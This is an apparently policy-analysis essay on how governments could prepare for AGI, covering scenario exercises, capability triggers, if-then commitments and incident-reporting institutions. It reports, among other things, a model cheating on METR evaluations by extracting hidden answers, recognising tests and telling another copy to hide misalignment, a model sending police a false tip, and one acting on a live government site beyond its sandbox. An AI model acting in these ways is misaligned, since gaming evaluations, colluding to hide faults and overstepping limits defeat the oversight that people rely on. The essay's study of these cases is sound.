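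| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About as capable as in 2025 but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | More advanced, though short of AGI, and mostly controllable | People gradually lose their influence over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War at machine speed |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
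| Rogue ASI | At least one uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction |

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, concludes that governments must prepare for the whole range of scenarios, including the arrival within five years of AGI or of superintelligence (ASI), which would greatly exceed human abilities. The workshop is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the organisers chose scenarios that would bring out neglected dangers rather than the most likely ones. Three of the five scenarios included a superintelligence, and the organisers sent participants a background paper describing all five in advance.

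The method is better at testing policies than at predicting the future. A ministry can ask whether each proposal would help in all five worlds or only one. Stronger cyber defences would probably be useful in any of them, while retraining programmes for displaced workers would do little about a rogue superintelligence. Canada can't control the leading American and Chinese developers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that, if the leading AI powers won't cooperate yet, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. But the scenarios jump from AI that falls short of AGI to superintelligence, so they miss the period just after AGI arrives, when a government would be dealing with Day 0.

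Legislators have also begun to take part in exercises. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes one held on 21 July 2026 with members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. A bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. OpenAI happened to admit its role in the Hugging Face breach the same day. Defense One (2026) reports that the attacks in the game involved stolen credentials, logistics systems and misinformation, and that the last one tricked an AI system into following malicious instructions. Reporters had to leave the room so that the lawmakers could speak more freely.

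### What the companies rehearse

NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* summarises a 9 October 2026 Axios report that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, electricity or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs "preparedness exercises" but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, so the account of its planning rests on Axios's sources.

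Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* notes that businesses often rehearse for emergencies. A bank may practise running its branches during a power cut. The AI companies are reportedly rehearsing mainly for the political reaction. They don't expect Congress to pass regulation under present conditions, but they want to influence the laws it considers after a disaster, and much of their planning is about educating its members.

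The planners expected Democrats to do well in the November midterm elections and then move quickly to shut down AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of the Axios article. They also expected Congress to run into difficulties, because many legislators know little about AI, the economy now depends on data-centre spending, and closing a company would not remove the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. European officials had faced that last problem in the second turn of RAND's exercise. The problem of open weights is real, although a company facing a shutdown has good reason to stress all of these obstacles.

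In Kingdon's terms, the companies are preparing proposals for a policy window they expect to open. If a disaster happens and nobody else has a workable bill, Congress may start with theirs. This could help, since the companies know how their systems work and which controls are technically possible. But they would also be drafting the rules for their own industry just after it had caused a disaster, when legislators were in a hurry.

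Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months, between April and October 2027. Their forecast shows how worried they are, but it will be hard to score because it has no probability or definition of "major". Outside specialists are less sure. In September, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, as calling the idea "far-fetched".

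### How much a rehearsal can prove

Girven describes RAND's aim as preparedness rather than prediction, which is sensible because the exercises would be a poor basis for prediction. The four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players, of whom only 17 were current or former government officials. Seven of those had been principals, the senior officials who would sit on the real committee. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had a single official among its 12 players.

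RAND also looked for officials whose work involved AI or who had shown an interest in it. Such a group may take an AI explanation seriously sooner than a real cabinet would. RAND chose the crises too, and its funders include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who are known for supporting work on catastrophic AI risks, though it says donors don't influence its findings. Players who spend two hours on a rogue AI will want tools for fighting one, but this doesn't show that a government should buy those tools before preparing for mass unemployment.

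Four runs are also very few. Suppose that only half of all such groups would want to attack the rogue agents. The chance that four independent groups would all want to is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16,

or about 6%, so agreement in every run is suggestive but not conclusive. The runs weren't fully independent either, because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the options after seeing earlier groups play. For comparison, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame with 580 players to test three hypotheses about technology and nuclear escalation. RAND's reports on Robot Insurgency and the other scenarios don't test hypotheses in this way.

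Readers also can't tell from the results whether the players chose well. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the agents spread around the world whatever the committee recommends in the first turn. Girven hopes to learn how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up, but the reports contain no measure of that quality. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* presents as a common finding that governments must develop crisis tools and plans long before a crisis. The format makes that conclusion almost inevitable, because players have only two hours and the tools that already exist.

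Exercises can also make Day 0 easier to recognize than it would be in reality. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, all the players receive confirmation together that AI agents are responsible, which makes it common knowledge. They also don't risk losing an election by taking the AI seriously. Two Moonshots and the European exercises are more realistic about the uncertainty because they left players unsure whether the company was right or whether there was a crisis at all, and players spent much of the discussion on those questions.

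Even so, an exercise doesn't need a representative sample to find a gap in a plan. If a committee wants to disconnect the most vulnerable power stations but nobody knows of a list, an official can ask the responsible department the next day whether one exists. The answer doesn't depend on who played. Repeating the exercise can help find more gaps, even with too few runs for statistics. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted to coordinate with companies and foreign governments, but only one group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phones.

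Exercises can also expose plans that work separately but not together, such as confronting China and asking for its help. Later runs could test some of the recommendations from earlier ones. RAND has said that future players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or may get a draft playbook to criticise. If groups that could trace the attack still spent most of the first turn arguing about China, faster attribution would be less useful than the first four groups believed.

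## Choosing a trigger and verifying it

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the players eventually learn for certain that AI agents carried out the attack. A real government would have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Officials in the European exercises wanted to settle that before a crisis, and one way to do so is to choose a policy trigger. There are four main candidates: somebody declares that AGI exists, a test measures a capability, AI visibly changes the economy or society, or an AI system causes an incident.

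| Trigger | Is it clear when it has happened? | How much warning does it give? | Can people manipulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public declaration | Yes, but the claim may be false | As much as the speaker chooses to give | Very easily |
| Measured capability | Only if officials fix the test and its scoring beforehand | The most, if testing comes before release | Fairly easily |
| Real-world effect | Often only months later | Little | With difficulty |
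| Incident | Usually, though its cause may not be | Some warning of a worse incident | Hard to fake, easier to hide |

Brockman lost nothing by welcoming reporters to the AGI era in September 2026. If saying this would have brought Astra under a strict licensing law, he could have kept quiet, and an expert panel like the one in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have had no claim to check.

Measuring capability gives more warning, because officials can test a model before its release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Gopal Sarma and colleagues at RAND, recommends using evidence of capability for security policy. A model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet.

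But tests become less useful as models improve. When researchers introduced MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have scored so close together in the high 80s that the results hardly distinguish them. Companies can also prepare a model for a particular test. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking that differed substantially from the version it released.

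Meta had a reason to want a high score, but a company that would face restrictions above a certain score would want a low one. It might get one by giving the model poor tools or too little time. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much the set-up can affect a result. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) recommends that testers make a serious effort to get the best possible performance out of a model.

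Real-world effects are harder to manipulate, since no company can easily fake a rise in national unemployment. But unemployment figures come late, and economists may disagree about whether AI caused the change. Sarma and colleagues think such effects are a suitable trigger for labour policy, which a government can adjust as it sees jobs disappear. They add that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, and that sudden, widespread automation could overwhelm them.

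Incidents are persuasive triggers. Nobody could dismiss the Hugging Face breach as marketing, for example. But it is hard to decide how serious an incident has to be. California set the threshold in its reporting law so high that the law did not cover the breach. However, penalising companies for every accident they reported would give them another reason not to report accidents.

### Lead time

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. If a measure stops being useful on date *T* and takes a period *R* to carry out, the trigger must fire by

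*T* − *R*.

Suppose a company plans to publish a model's weights on 1 December. Nobody can recall the weights after that. If the government needs four months to pass a law against publication, the trigger must fire by 1 August. If testing the model takes another six weeks, the tests must start by the middle of June. But if officials already have a power they can use in three days, as the US government did when it stopped Fable 5, they can wait until 28 November to act. Preparing a legal power can therefore give officials as much extra time as a better warning system would.

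The last chance to act usefully may come before anything dramatic has happened. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that we should plan around the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He thinks it could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI.

He gives three examples. In one, a company keeps a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors are about to build and release their own. In another, much weaker AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition to slowing down is too strong. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously. A trigger based on economic effects would probably fire too late in the second example, because the profits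 that set it off would also have created the opposition.

A commenter objected that a point of no return exists only relative to the available interventions. The last moment at which you can stop a falling ball, for example, depends on how strong your net is. The commenter also doubted that anyone could usually identify a single such point, because influence is lost gradually. Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the point to be relative to a particular group's influence, and his essay allows that the loss may take years.

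The objection helps with choosing triggers because it implies that each measure has its own last useful date. A government could still fine a company the day after the company published a model's weights, but it could no longer keep the weights secret. A single date for "acting on AGI" would hide that difference.

Lead time also affects where to set a capability threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, that this length doubles every four months, and that the government needs a year to respond. The length will double three times in that year, so the trigger must fire at

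160 ÷ 2³ = 20 hours.

If the doubling time is seven months, roughly the pace since 2019 according to Sarma and colleagues, the threshold could be about 49 hours. Either way, the trigger has to fire while the model is still well short of dangerous, so some people will think the government is overreacting. The Carnegie Endowment's if-then paper recommends a similar "buffer", in which companies act when tests suggest a dangerous capability is near.

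### False alarms

Setting a trigger early makes false alarms more likely. Suppose that 2% of the models a government tests have some dangerous capability. The test detects 90% of these, but it also raises a false alarm for 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless models. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

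18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

Danger is about thirteen times as likely given the alarm as it was before, but the alarm is still probably false. An official who knew only that the test "catches 90% of dangerous models" could easily conclude that the alarm is probably correct.

Whether to act on a 27% chance depends on the cost of a mistake. Say that responding to a real danger gains 10 units and responding to a false alarm costs *c*. If *p* is the probability of danger, responding is worthwhile when

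10*p* > *c*(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* > *c* / (10 + *c*).

A measure that does 1 unit of harm if the alarm is false is justified when the probability that the alarm is correct is above about 9%, and one that does 5 units of harm only when it is above about 33%. After a single alarm, the government should take the first measure and hold off on the second. The first might be to guard the model's weights more closely and order another test, and the second might be to stop the model's release.

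If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the probability would rise to about 87%, and the expensive measure would be justified too. A government with uncertain alarms should therefore prepare graded responses. With only one response, it would have to either do nothing when the probability is 27% or do too much.

Real tests are rarely fully independent. If two laboratories use the same flawed questions, the second alarm adds little evidence. Waiting for a second test also uses up lead time. The calculation assumes that both measures bring a benefit of 10 units when the danger is real. If stopping the release would prevent a much worse disaster, for a benefit of 50 units, it would be justified when the probability of danger is above 9%, the same threshold as for the other measure. Officials who agree about the test can therefore still disagree about the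 response, because some fear a catastrophe and others expect only moderate harm.

### Measuring GPT-5.6 Sol

These calculations assume that a test gives one definite result, but a June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol gave three. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

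The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. On others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a hidden set of tests.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
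| Leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

With the invented 20-hour threshold, the trigger doesn't fire under METR's usual scoring. It fires if METR leaves out the cheating, and if METR counts cheating as success, the model is well past the 160 hours at which it was supposed to become dangerous. For any threshold between the lowest and highest figures, the scoring convention determines whether the trigger fires.

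None of the conventions is obviously right. A model that steals an answer hasn't shown it could do the work honestly, so counting the attempt as a success probably exaggerates its programming ability. But if it could have done the work and took the shortcut anyway, counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability. Finding a flaw in the test is also a skill that a security agency would want to know about. Excluding the cheating attempts, a seemingly fair compromise, removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

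A law should specify the scoring method in advance, because otherwise the company and the government would argue about it after seeing the results. The results would still be uncertain, since even under METR's usual method, 20 hours lies well inside the confidence interval.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It looked instead at other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and at the long-term trend in AI. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. This approach was reasonable, but it relied on the kind of expert judgement that a numerical trigger is supposed to replace.

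### If-then commitments

The most developed proposal for AI triggers is the if-then commitment. A company or government commits in advance to a rule such as "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and agrees to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, Holden Karnofsky works through the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get that help from it, and could keep it, even unreleased, only if terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights.

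People can accept the rule whether they think this capability is imminent or decades away. If it is decades away, the rule requires little more than running the tests.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested six capabilities as triggers, or "tripwires":

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a state programme with moderate resources deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
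- making professional persuasion much more effective for each dollar spent;
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws;
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it.

None of these requires anybody to define AGI. Mythos Preview plausibly met the fifth only sixteen months after Karnofsky published the list.

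Karnofsky wanted tripwires only for threats that could do enormous damage and are hard to guard against. As a rough guide, he looked for a real possibility of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. Fraud might not qualify, because early cases could lead banks to invest in better detection before the losses grew too large.

He also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. For the first tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeded, no practical test could offer reassurance, and the developer should assume the model might well be dangerous. Easier tests would still be useful, because a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the hard one.

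Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers that come closer to Day 0. One is that AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Either should lead governments to reconsider any plan that assumes AGI is far off.

A trigger based on time horizon would be hard to apply. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was between one and two working days under METR's usual scoring, but nearly seven working weeks when cheating counted as success. A trigger based on the share of AI research that is automated depends on information that AI companies keep to themselves, and on what counts as research. A company whose AI wrote most of its code while people chose every experiment could report either a high or a low share. Automating more research might also only keep progress at its current pace.

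Sarma and colleagues want these triggers to start a reassessment and warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. They point out that AI systems have passed professional exams and quickly mastered tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. But no government had committed in advance to act on those milestones, so this is weak evidence against making such commitments. The stronger objection is that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. An automatic reassessment with a deadline would partly meet this objection, because officials would have to make a decision but could choose the response.

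### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic adopted a stricter trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, pledging to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a "binary trigger". Anthropic dropped the pledge in a new version of the policy published on 24 February 2026.

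Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development. The company now divides its plans into measures it will take whatever its rivals do and more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. This argument suits Anthropic, which can now keep selling its models, but other companies' behaviour does affect how much good a lone pause would do.

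Anthropic (2026) also reports that the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

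Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case. In 2025 it still introduced stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, before it was sure they were necessary. Under the false-alarm calculation, that was the right choice for an inexpensive measure. A pause would have cost the company far more and so would have required much stronger evidence.

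As Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. OpenAI's board had the opposite incentive under the Microsoft contract. In both cases, the organisation that decided whether the trigger had fired had a large stake in the answer.

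Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research group GovAI, were critical at first because they feared that Anthropic would become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies would weaken their own promises. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy contained an escape clause in case competitors did not adopt similar safeguards. They came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest than to keep a pledge it would not follow. They also welcomed Anthropic's promise to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

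Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments, led the work on the new version. In a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took "significant responsibility" for the change. He had warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities and that regulation would eventually have to replace them. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

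Self-imposed triggers can therefore get a company to prepare safeguards it can afford, but a government should not count on them to stop the company when stopping would be expensive. A legal trigger that bound every domestic competitor would remove much of Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pledge. But it would not make the biological tests clearer or bind developers in other countries.

### Checking before announcing

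Astronomers have a protocol for a similar problem. In 1989 the International Academy of Astronautics adopted principles for researchers in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, who think they have detected a signal. Under these principles, researchers should first look for a natural or human explanation and ask colleagues elsewhere to check the signal independently. If the signal is confirmed, they should announce it openly and share the data. Nobody should send a reply before international consultations. The protocol is voluntary, and the Academy revised it in 2010.

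A signal called BLC1 shows how this can go wrong. In April and May 2019, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia observed Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for the Breakthrough Listen project. The telescope alternated between the star and other parts of the sky, because interference from human technology should usually appear in both sets of observations. When researchers searched the data the following year, they found a narrow radio signal that seemed to appear only when the telescope pointed at the star.

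The *Guardian* reported BLC1 in December 2020, while the team was still checking the signal. The following October, the team published its conclusion that BLC1 was human interference that had happened to come and go in time with the telescope's movements. The team had found dozens of similar signals at related frequencies, some of which appeared when the telescope was pointing elsewhere.

The false-alarm calculation shows why the team was right to be cautious. The search had picked up more than four million narrow signals, and with so many chances for a coincidence, even the most convincing candidate was more likely to be interference than a message from another civilisation. A government that tests many AI models in many ways will also get some striking results by chance.

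Officials should also expect news of an alarm to leak before they have finished checking it. They could prepare a short statement of what has been observed, who is checking it and when the next result is due. The false report about the radio signal BLC1 did little harm, but a false report that a rival state had built AGI might lead a government to start the crash programme described earlier.

The comparison with astronomy is limited because an AI company may prefer to keep a discovery secret, while an astronomer who finds a signal usually wants to publish it. Other observatories can also point their own telescopes at the same star, but outsiders can test a company's model only if the company gives them access. When METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve its report. METR said it had not changed any conclusions as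 a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Unlike the interference that astronomers have to rule out, an AI model can also recognise that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was so easy to see. If a later model appeared much better behaved, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release could not settle whether it had, and that investigators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

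The BLC1 team took about a year to complete its checks, which would be too long if an AI model's abilities were doubling every few months. A government can't always finish verifying before it acts, but it can take minor, reversible measures after the first alarm. It can also set a date by which officials must decide on major measures, even if the evidence is still incomplete.

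## What institutions need in place beforehand

A government that has chosen a trigger still needs someone to report that the trigger event may have occurred, people who can check the report, and the power to respond. By December 2026 the American government had begun to build several of these, mostly since October and mostly to deal with AI accidents. The new arrangements are much less suited to a claim of AGI, which could come from a company whose system is working as planned.

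### Early notice from developers

If a developer tells the government early, officials can use part of the disclosure gap to prepare. Several laws, and at least one bill, set deadlines:

| Law or bill | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that a safety incident has happened | 72 hours |
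| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving a model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act | The developer learns that a model passes, or will pass, a threshold for the computing power used in training | Two weeks |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | A critical safety incident, including one in internal use | 72 hours |

Only the EU's two-week deadline can start without an accident, and from that notice the European Commission learns that a large model exists but not what it can do. Under the other rules, a company whose AGI followed instructions would have no incident to report.

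SB 53 goes a little further by making the largest developers send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would come closest to covering Day 0. It would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can automate AI research or greatly speed it up, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

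Reporting deadlines also depend on somebody noticing the incident. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A 72-hour deadline starting at detection would have shortened the delay of about two months or more by a few days at most. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, could help if auditors check whether a company's monitoring would catch such behaviour. But an audit covers how a company was working at the time, so it can't replace a phone call when a new model turns out to be far more capable than expected.

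The federal government has asked AI developers to report incidents faster but does not yet require it. In October, Anthropic disclosed that another model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was meant to use failed to load. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) says the Force is considering mandatory reporting.

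Hoefer points out that a candid report could also help a prosecutor or plaintiff prove what a company knew and when. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says the Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Some protection is probably worth having, but it should cover the act of reporting and not the conduct reported, so that a careless company can't escape liability for an incident just by reporting it.

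### Protected channels for insiders

If a company hides what it has built, officials will probably have to hear about it from an employee. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI has begun to speed up its own research tenfold. Some employees think this threatens national security, but they don't know whom to contact or when anyone would take them seriously, so the government loses its best source.

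SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, but its main protections apply to staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who maintains the training data might see the same evidence but be less sure that the law protects her. General whistleblower laws may not help her either, because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and building AGI is legal.

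Congress may fill the gap. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protections for AI staff could win a supermajority there. He wants Congress to act on AI, so he may be overestimating the support.

Legal protection for whistleblowers is of little use unless they have someone competent to report to. Wasil and colleagues recommend at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. They also want a government agency to interview employees of frontier AI companies regularly, as inspectors do in nuclear security and aviation. Interviews have an advantage over a hotline because employees don't have to decide to become whistleblowers. If the agency interviews fifty people, the company will also find it harder to work out who raised the alarm.

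### A team that can check the claim

Within a few days, officials would need to know whether the system exists, whether it can perform as well on tasks its makers haven't seen, and how much people helped it. These questions are narrower than whether the system is AGI, and a small team could make progress on all of them.

The United States already has some of the staff it would need. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* names two federal centres that work on AI, one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one at the National Security Agency. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested frontier models. But the June executive order concentrated on tests of hacking ability, which could miss a system that is mediocre at hacking but can do most office work.

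California is also trying to build up private testers. One new law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for risk, and another, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the governor has ordered state agencies to fast-track both.

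The most serious gap is access. A team that has to negotiate a confidentiality agreement on the first morning may not run a test until the second day. Wasil and colleagues suggest stationing government auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. An inspector who already had a login and a security clearance could begin within the hour. Resident inspectors might also come to favor the company, so the government would need to rotate them and let outsiders repeat their work.

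The team would also need a private set of tasks in fields such as law, accounting and engineering, with specialists on call to mark the answers. Preparing the tasks would cost little, and they would be useful for ordinary evaluations even if nobody ever claimed to have built AGI.

### Somebody in charge

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton's job includes developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build the system through which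 companies report incidents.

This is progress, because a president would now know whom to call. But Clayton also runs the American intelligence agencies, and the Force's first task is to write recommendations. An emergency needs a duty officer who can wake people up and tell them what to do. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* also describes a separate Justice Department group that will coordinate AI investigations and act as the department's main contact with the Force. Somebody should write down which body decides when they disagree.

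The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) proposes a more permanent arrangement, a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. It would bring together intelligence, planning and policy without controlling AI development. A hub with a basis in law would be harder for the next president to abolish. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy with congressional authorisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

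### Legal powers

The government used export controls to stop Fable 5 within three days, which shows that it can act quickly against a product that foreigners use. An AGI that a company used only for its own research would be harder to stop this way. An export order could lock out the company's foreign staff, possibly including some of its safety researchers, while the model kept running.

California has proposed a more suitable power. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. Random Lengths News describes the recommendations as proposals, so the state could not have used these powers on a Day 0 in December.

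The federal government needs a clear list of the powers it already has. Michael said on 4 November that the Force would publish the laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies "in the next week or two", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He said the aim was to reassure the public and forestall legislation that might "kill the industry". An official choosing a power in an emergency would also find this list useful, especially if it said how long each power takes to use and what evidence a court would expect.

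A new emergency power should probably be narrow. It might let one named official order a developer to keep its records, stop making new copies of a model and delay its release for 14 days. The official would have to give written reasons, and the company could challenge them in court within 48 hours. The order would not let the government take or use the model. The law creating the power should expire after a few years unless Congress renews it.

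Whether a power expires by default matters because the president can veto its repeal. If Congress passes a permanent power that most members later regret, and the president wants to keep it, repeal takes two-thirds majorities, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If the power instead lapses unless Congress renews it, 218 members of the House can end it by voting against renewal.

### Agreed steps with companies

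Companies and officials can agree on many steps without a new law. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. Under these practices, companies should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and should be able to block agents or shut them down quickly. According to National Law Review, companies should also hold drills and resume work after an incident only when their leaders are satisfied with the remaining risk.

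The three agencies also defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The visa applications seem to fit this definition. It is much broader than California's, which did not cover the Hugging Face breach. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses.

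These practices would still give a company that had built a well-behaved AGI little guidance on what to do next. It would need a separate agreement, perhaps a 72-hour standstill. During that time, the company would not release the system or give it more computing power, and it would preserve its logs and let government testers in. In return, officials would promise not to pass the company's secrets to rivals or the military. These terms would be easier to negotiate before either side knew which company would have to follow them.

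NIST's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish formal incident reports from information sharing, which is continuous and runs in both directions. News of a surprising new ability fits better under information sharing. A company that talks to officials every week can tell them about the ability without first having to decide that it is momentous.

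### Telling the public

In the first hours, a government would need one spokesperson and a short statement of what it knew, what it was checking and when it would speak again. It could draft most of the statement now. The statement should also list things people don't need to do, such as withdraw their savings.

The US government has made announcements about AI harder to word clearly. An executive order of 29 September adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI in general, and Trump told officials to use it in official documents. A press release about a "super intelligence incident" could therefore describe a minor error, such as an AI agent filling in the wrong visa form. Because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for something far more powerful, some people would panic over such an error, while others would learn to ignore the term and might miss an announcement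 of strong AI.

People may also not believe a president who announces that AGI exists. Stan (2026) notes in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that Trump has called warnings of AI doom a hoax. If he then confirmed that AGI existed, his supporters might be more inclined to believe him because he had been a skeptic, while his opponents might suspect a political motive. Both groups would find the announcement more convincing if he made it jointly with the testers, or with an allied government that had checked the results itself.

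### Contact with other governments

A foreign government that learned of an American AGI from the news might assume that Washington controlled it. A direct channel would let American officials tell that government that they had not confirmed the claim and were not mobilising.

The United States and China have been trying for three years to set up a channel for discussing AI's dangers, starting with high-level talks in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the conversation to export controls. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos alarmed both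 governments.

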